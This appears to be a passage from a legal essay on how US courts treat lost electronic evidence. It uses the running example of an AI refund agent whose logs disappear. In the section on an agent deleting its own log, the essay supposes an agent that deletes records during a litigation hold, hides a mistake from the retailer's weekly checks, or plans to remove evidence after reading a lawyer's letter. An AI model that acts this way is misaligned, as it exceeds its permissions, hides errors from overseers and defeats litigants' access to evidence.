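A hold can fail even after careful testing, and the retailer may have to tell the court that its log entries for the $450 refund no longer exist. The judge's options then depend mainly on Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took its present form on December 1, 2015. The rule covers only electronic information, as *Rule 37(e)* explains, so older law still governs a shredded paper file. Before 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a careless loss could justify an adverse inference. *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific “Intent to Deprive” Requirement* (Allman, 2024) explains that judges can now allow one only if a party meant to keep the information from the other side, so even gross negligence is not enough.

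### The questions in Rule 37(e)

The blog e-Discovery Team reproduces the rule's text, which a judge can apply as five questions:

1. Should the party have preserved the information, because it was in a lawsuit or expected one?
2. Did the information disappear because the party failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Is it impossible to restore or replace the information through discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence?
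4. Did the loss harm the other party's case?
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other party of the information's use in the lawsuit?

If the answer to any of questions 1 to 3 is no, the rule gives the judge no power to act. If the loss harmed the other party's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". If the party that lost the information intended to deprive the other party of it, the judge may go further and presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, dismiss a plaintiff's case, or enter judgment against a defendant without a trial. A judge who finds intent doesn't also have to find harm, but *Amended Rule 37(e)* reports that the drafters revised their official note to stress that intent alone does not justify the harshest measures.

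In the refund case, the payment company's statement partly replaces the lost log. It shows that $450 went to Customer B, which is nearly all the evidence Customer A needs to recover the price of the coat. But it can't show that the same fault in the agent kept other customers from getting their refunds, which their lawyers need to prove to bring a class action. Losing the log therefore harms the class action much more than it harms Customer A's own claim.

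Curative measures can be fairly mild. In *EPAC Technologies v. HarperCollins Christian Publishing*, the judge told jurors that one party had negligently failed to preserve data and that they could give this whatever weight they thought appropriate. A federal appeals court approved the instruction in 2020. Without a finding of intent, a judge can let lawyers argue that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it, but can't tell jurors that they may presume this from the loss alone.

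Jurors may not notice that distinction. When they seem likely to overreact to carelessness, Allman recommends telling them that they may presume the missing evidence was unfavourable only if they first find intent. Most judges decide intent themselves, but some leave it to the jury, especially when it depends on whether a witness is telling the truth.

The table applies the rule to four ways in which the refund log could be missing.

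| Question | Routine deletion before any duty | A hold that missed a vendor | The agent deleted its log | The retailer never logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a duty to preserve it? | No | Yes | Yes, if the retailer already expected a suit | There was nothing to preserve |
| Did the retailer take reasonable steps? | Irrelevant | Probably not, if it could have exported the data | Doubtful, if the agent had permission to delete | Irrelevant |
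| Was there intent to deprive? | Irrelevant | Unlikely without other evidence | Unsettled | Irrelevant |
| Likely result | No measures | Curative measures, if the loss did harm | At least curative measures, if the loss did harm | No measures |

### Deletion before and after the duty begins

Suppose the retailer deleted log entries after 60 days instead of six months. The entries for the March 10 refund would be gone on May 9, five weeks before Customer A's message about a lawyer. The retailer would probably have had no duty to preserve them yet, so the judge could not act under Rule 37(e). Customers' lawyers can reduce this risk by writing to the retailer early. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, advises them to send a letter that demands preservation, states an intention to sue and lists the data they want. For an agent, the list should include the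 log, the prompt, the tool settings and any copies held by vendors.

Courts look at when the duty to preserve records began, even if the company issued a hold later. The law firm Sidley describes a 2024 case in which Nathaniel Lockridge had left Safelite, an auto-glass company, for a competitor. Safelite threatened legal action on August 27, 2021, but Lockridge's phone went on deleting text messages after 30 days until the following February. Lockridge claimed he didn't know about the setting, which the judge found implausible after four years of disappearing messages, but the judge still treated the loss as negligence. The judge allowed Safelite to tell the jury about the deletion, allowed both sides to argue about what it meant, and ordered Lockridge to pay legal costs. The retailer would find it even harder to claim ignorance, because its own engineers chose the deletion period.

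### A hold that missed the vendor

Sidley's *Charlestown Capital Advisors LLC v. Acero Junction Inc* describes the 2020 case of that name, in which a defence lawyer asked an employee to search a departed co-president's e-mails and set aside the relevant ones. The lawyer did nothing more with them for about two months. When the lawyer asked for the file, the employee found that the Google server automatically deleted documents after 15 days. The judge ordered curative measures but refused to end the case in the plaintiff's favour, because there was no clear and convincing evidence of intent.

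A retailer that preserved its own log but forgot to ask the model provider to keep its 30-day copy could expect similar treatment. Losing the provider's copy would do little harm if the retailer's own log survived, unless the customer had reason to doubt that log. The retailer would have a better defence if it had asked the provider to keep the data and the provider had failed to. According to the drafters' note, a cloud service may fail for reasons outside a party's reasonable control.

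During its copyright case against OpenAI, The New York Times lost logs from ChatExplorer, an internal tool that uses OpenAI's models. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs* recounts that the newspaper's lawyers had ordered a hold, but the employee in charge believed the system kept logs for a year, when it kept them for only 90 days. The court imposed no measures because the logs weren't relevant to the case. The retailer couldn't use that defence, since its refund log is central to the dispute.

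Kilpatrick Townsend finds that courts apply the ordinary rules to AI records rather than a special standard. Some practical uncertainty remains because, as Subject to Inquiry points out, courts do not appear to have considered what counts as a reasonable step for an AI system.

### When carelessness looks like intent

The rule refers to a party's intent but, as Yablon (2017) points out in *Byte Marks*, doesn't specify how to determine what a company intended. Judges usually infer it from when and how employees deleted the data, what they chose to keep, and whether the company had a preservation policy. Allman describes most of the cases below, and Logikcull, which sells discovery software, describes the one against ADM.

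| Case | What happened | Did the court find intent? |
|---|---|---|
| *Moody v. CSX Transportation* (2017) | "Stunningly derelict" failure to preserve a train's event recorder data | Yes |
| *O'Berry v. Turner*, against ADM (2016) | A manager tried to preserve a truck driver's log, but a series of blunders followed | Yes |
| *Skanska v. Bagelheads* (2023) | No effort to preserve phone data until at least seven months after the hold | Yes |
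| *Government Employees Health Association v. Actelion* (2023) | Someone approved a deletion, "just as likely" through inattention | No |

The text of the rule excludes even gross negligence, but in three of these cases the courts inferred intent from extreme carelessness. Two of the three concerned machine logs, the records most like an agent's. In the ADM case, the court accepted that there was no direct evidence of a deliberate act but concluded that intent was the only explanation for such "irresponsible and shiftless behavior". A retailer that handled its refund log that badly could not count on incompetence as a defence.

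### Google's disappearing chats

The closest test of a short default deletion period involves Google's internal chats. From 2008, Google deleted many employees' messages after 24 hours unless they turned the history setting on, according to the ABA Journal. Google let employees under a litigation hold decide which chats to save, and did not stop automatically deleting their messages until February 2023, more than two years into the litigation.

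Three federal judges criticised this practice in separate antitrust cases. In the case that the games company Epic brought over Google's app store, Judge James Donato found that Google had "willfully failed to preserve" relevant business communications, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) restated. He told jurors they could presume the lost chats were unfavourable to Google, but he did not end the case in Epic's favour, saying it "will not be decided on the basis of lost Chat Communications". In December 2023 the jury found that Google had an unlawful monopoly, as Dechert's *Historic Jury Verdict Finds Google Monopolized Google Play Store* (2023) reports, but nobody can tell how much the missing chats contributed to the verdict.

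In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta imposed no sanctions on Google for failing to preserve evidence in the government's case over its search engine, which he decided without a jury. He had already found Google liable on the surviving evidence, and said sanctions would not "move the needle". But he warned that a company that "puts the onus on its employees" to preserve evidence "does so at its own peril", according to Deccan Herald's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024). In the case over online advertising, Judge Leonie Brinkema said Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable" but saw no need for sanctions because she had ruled for the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*.

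These rulings are a warning, but not a very strong deterrent. All three judges objected to what Google had done, but only Donato's finding affected a trial. In May 2025, plaintiffs in a related New York case asked for permission to seek an adverse inference there too. They argued that the other courts did not draw one only because those courts had already found Google liable (summarised in Edelman, *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*).

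Agent logs also disappear by default, but it may be harder to prove why. In the New York case, the plaintiffs cited employees' discussions of what to say where. An agent doesn't usually leave that kind of evidence about its log settings, so the customer's lawyers would have to look for it in the e-mails of the people who chose those settings. Mehta's warning would apply at least as strongly to a company that let an agent decide which of its own records to save.

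Reliable figures on how often courts have imposed severe measures since 2015 are hard to find. Sanctions were rare even under the looser law before then. A search of federal opinions from 1987 through 2009 found only 230 cases that imposed sanctions over electronic evidence. Allman (2020) writes that the new rule has made adverse inferences harder to obtain, and that some lawyers call it the "end of sanctions". Allman's later article lists nearly 50 decisions from 2015 to early 2024 that considered whether to let the jury decide intent. In several of them the judge refused, and the list doesn't show how often lost evidence led to no motion.

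### An agent that deletes its own log

Suppose the retailer starts a hold on June 15, but the refund agent still has permission to delete files. In July the agent runs short of storage and deletes the March entries. None of the rulings Kilpatrick Townsend surveys involves anything like this, and no US court seems to have decided whether such a deletion could count as the company's intentional act.

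It would be easier to show that the retailer failed to take reasonable steps. The drafters' note recognizes that a party may be unable to prevent losses from floods or malware attacks, but it says courts may ask how far the party knew of such risks and protected against them. The retailer itself set this agent's permissions, and other companies' agents are publicly known to have deleted working databases. A judge could therefore order curative measures without deciding what the agent intended.

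An adverse inference requires intent, and to show it, the customer's lawyers would probably start from the law on employees. Companies can act only through others, and courts already attribute employees' conduct to the company under a version of *respondeat superior*, the doctrine that makes employers answer for what employees do in their jobs. If courts didn't treat an agent's acts the same way, a company could escape the harshest measures by handing its record-keeping to an agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar attempt to avoid responsibility for software when it held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot. That case concerned negligence, however, so the tribunal did not have to find that anyone intended to mislead the passenger.

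The retailer's lawyers could reply that an AI agent isn't a legal agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An instrument has no intent that a court could attribute to its owner. Rule 37(e) was also written to exclude careless losses. Attributing a model's unpredictable choice to the retailer would punish it as a deliberate wrongdoer when its staff had been careless at most. Even for human employees, the *Restatement* excludes independent conduct that doesn't serve the employer at all.

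Kolt identifies information asymmetry and discretionary authority among the main problems that AI agents create for their users. Both weaken the case for treating the deletion as the retailer's own choice, since its staff may not have known what the agent was doing or why. But the retailer gave the agent its discretion and could have restricted it.

A court could avoid the question of machine intent by looking only at people. Singapore's highest court did this in 2020 in *Quoine v. B2C2*, a dispute over trades between computer programs at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. That works less well for a language model, because nobody writes its choices in advance, but a US judge could still examine what people at the retailer did. Someone may have told the agent to "clean up" the disputed refunds, or seen it delete one batch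 of entries and left its permissions unchanged. Yablon argues that the rule should allow severe sanctions for egregious and systematic losses even when managers only failed to act. Focusing on people's conduct seems the most likely approach to succeed, because it fits existing cases and doesn't require a theory of machine intent.

Even if a court attributed the agent's purpose to the retailer, that purpose would have to be to deprive someone of evidence. An agent that deletes logs to free up storage space doesn't have that purpose. An agent that hides a mistake from the retailer's own weekly checks probably doesn't either, since it isn't thinking about a lawsuit. An agent that had read the lawyer's letter and then planned to remove the evidence would come much closer. Its reasoning trace might prove this, but the trace may not give the real reason, and the agent may have deleted it with everything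 else.

The customer might also ask the judge to go beyond Rule 37(e) and use the court's inherent power to control litigation, but this route is uncertain at best because courts have disagreed about whether the rule allows it. The Practising Law Institute (2018) describes a case in which the court used this power to punish intentional deletion, holding that the rule covers only failures to preserve information. But *Not-so-New E-Discovery Amendments Are Making a Lasting Impression* (Jablonski, 2020) lists several decisions, including one by a federal appeals court, holding that the rule prevents courts from using that power.

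### A company that never kept a log

The duty to preserve evidence doesn't require anyone to create a record, so a retailer that never logged the agent's lookup has lost nothing under Rule 37(e). Taken alone, the rule can therefore reward companies for logging less. A retailer that logs everything and carelessly loses a month of entries can face curative measures that a competitor with logging switched off from the start would not.

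Other laws partly correct this. Brokerage firms must record every customer order, and the EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk systems. Since 1977, US securities law has required public companies to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. That requirement would cover the $450 payment, but probably not the search that led the agent to Customer B.

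A judge can sometimes order a company to start logging. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued a file-sharing site that had left its server logs switched off. The court held that the data existed briefly in the server's memory, and ordered the site to preserve them from then on. Agents' tool calls also pass through memory, so a customer's lawyer could ask for the same order, though it would not recover records of calls made before it was issued.

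The lack of a log can also hurt the company that chose not to keep one. Customer A can prove the return with a receipt and the missing payment with a bank statement, and the retailer would have no evidence to rebut them. The customer could also argue that letting an agent make payments without recording why is negligent. But the customer would struggle to prove that better logging would have prevented the loss, and many states restrict negligence claims over purely financial harm. A rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination is in a worse position, because only the missing log could show how the agent compared the candidates.

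Yablon goes further, arguing that many companies should have a duty to run a reasonable system for keeping electronic information. A company that consciously decided not to have one could then face severe penalties. Courts could use this argument against a company that deliberately set its agent logs to expire after an hour. Using it against a company that never created logs would take a further step, because the rule still requires that something was lost.

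Shifting the burden of proof would be a more direct answer. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), an employer had not kept the proper records of working hours that the law required. The Supreme Court let workers prove their hours by reasonable inference, and the employer then had to disprove them. A legislature could similarly have courts presume that a customer's account of a refund is correct unless the company's log shows otherwise. This presumption would also help dishonest customers whenever a log failed by accident, so companies would need to be able to rebut it with other evidence. The *Mt. Clemens* rule also relied on an existing duty to keep records, which most deployers of agents don't have.

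The EU has adopted a version of this for defective products, including software. For products sold after December 9, 2026, courts must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. But defendants only have to disclose evidence at their disposal, so the rule helps little if nobody kept a log. The law is also limited to injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't cover missing refunds.

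### When destroying a log is a crime

Rule 37(e) governs the consequences within a lawsuit, but some deletions are also crimes. 18 USC 1519, which comes from Section 802 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, makes it a crime to knowingly alter, destroy, conceal or falsify a record with intent to obstruct or influence a federal agency's investigation or a bankruptcy case. It applies even if the person had no duty to preserve the record or the record can be replaced.

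| | Severe measures under Rule 37(e) | 18 USC 1519 |
|---|---|---|
| What the person must intend to affect | Another party's use of the information in the lawsuit | A federal agency's matter or a bankruptcy, even one that is only contemplated |
| Standard of proof | Judges differ; some require clear and convincing evidence | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
| Falsified entries | Covered only if they caused a loss of information | Covered |
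| Worst result | Losing the case | Up to 20 years in prison |

In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court limited the statute's words "tangible object" to things that record or preserve information, so a fisherman who threw undersized fish overboard had not violated the statute. That limit does not exclude agent logs, because they are plainly records.

The customer's private lawsuit would not normally count as a federal agency's matter. But suppose the retailer's head of payments hears that the Federal Trade Commission may investigate its refunds and has an engineer delete the log. If both understand the purpose of the deletion, both may have committed the crime. Having an agent delete the log would not protect them, because a separate statute treats anyone who wilfully causes a criminal act as having committed it themselves. 18 USC 1512(c)(1) also covers people who corruptly destroy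 records to keep them out of an official proceeding, which can include a private suit in federal court.

If an agent deletes its log without being told to, its owner's carelessness is not a crime under 18 USC 1519. Prosecutors would need to find a person who knew about the deletion and wanted it to obstruct an investigation. A company also does not violate the statute merely by failing to create a record.

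### Getting a surviving log into evidence

If the log survives, the party that wants to use it must first authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence for a jury to find that the log is what the party claims it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can meet this requirement by describing the system that produced the record and showing that the system gives accurate results. For the refund log, an engineer could explain how the logging service receives and stores each tool call.

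Two provisions added in 2017 let the retailer use a written certificate instead of calling the engineer as a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, and Rule 902(14) covers copies verified by digital identification, usually by comparing hashes. Matching hashes prove only that the copy is identical to the original file. The retailer must notify the other side in advance and let it inspect the records and the certificate.

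The certificate should also distinguish between the logging system and the model. An engineer may be able to certify that the service accurately recorded the agent's choice of order 1170, even though the choice was wrong. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses an October 2025 memo to the federal committee on evidence rules. According to the memo, the rule confuses authentication with reliability, but abolishing it could have unintended consequences for simple machine records.

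The log must also satisfy the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. The rule applies only to statements by people, and an agent log contains both text that people typed and material that software generated automatically. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that a map pin and coordinates that Google Earth had generated automatically were not hearsay, but said that a label typed by a person would be.

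| Part of the log | Who offers it | Is it hearsay? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment tool's confirmation | Either side | Generally not, since no person made a statement |
| Customer A's message, "I returned the coat" | Customer A | Yes, if A offers it to prove the return |
| The same message | Retailer | No, it is the opponent's own statement |
| Supervisor's note approving a refund | Customer A | Generally not, since an employee of the opponent wrote it about their work |
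| The same note | Retailer | Yes, but the business-records exception may apply |
| Agent's reasoning trace | Either side | Probably not, since a model is not a person |

An AI agent's reasoning trace reads like a witness's explanation, but nobody can cross-examine the model about it, and the hearsay rule wasn't written for such text. A judge can still exclude the trace if its risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

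The business-records exception, Rule 803(6), admits a record if someone with knowledge made it at about the time of the event and making such records was a regular practice of the business. The other side can still have the record excluded by showing that it is untrustworthy. The supervisor's note could qualify if supervisors always record their approvals. Customer A's message usually would not qualify merely because the retailer's log contains it, since customers have no business duty to report accurately. A log the retailer started only after the dispute began would also be weaker, because it would look like preparation for the lawsuit.

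### The stalled rule on machine-generated evidence

Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702, the standard for expert testimony, to some AI evidence. It would cover machine output that a party offers without an expert witness, if a human giving the same opinion would have to qualify as an expert. The output would have to be based on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

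Rule 707 probably wouldn't affect an entry recording a $450 payment, because the entry isn't an opinion. But the retailer might have a model read the entries for all 175,000 refunds and offer as evidence the model's conclusion that the agent had made no other mistakes. The retailer would then have to show that the model was reliable at finding such mistakes. The customer's lawyers would have to show the same if they used a model to find misdirected refunds.

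The proposal has stalled. It was open to public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. In May 2026, the advisory committee decided not to advance it. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in June the committee that oversees all the federal rules sent it back for revision and further study, together with the separate issue of deepfakes. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported plans for a small fall 2026 conference on the draft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

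Critics disagree about what is wrong with the draft. The American Bar Association calls it redundant. According to Williams (2026), in *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department also thinks that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence, and that the proposal addresses speculative future needs. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objects that the central term, "machine-generated evidence", is too vague because it literally covers even a computer printout.

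For now, judges have to apply the existing rules. Williams advises lawyers to prepare evidence of how an AI system works and how well it has been validated, because any final rule will probably draw on the same principles of reliability. A retailer that plans to analyse its refund log with a model should therefore test the model on refunds with known outcomes and keep the results.
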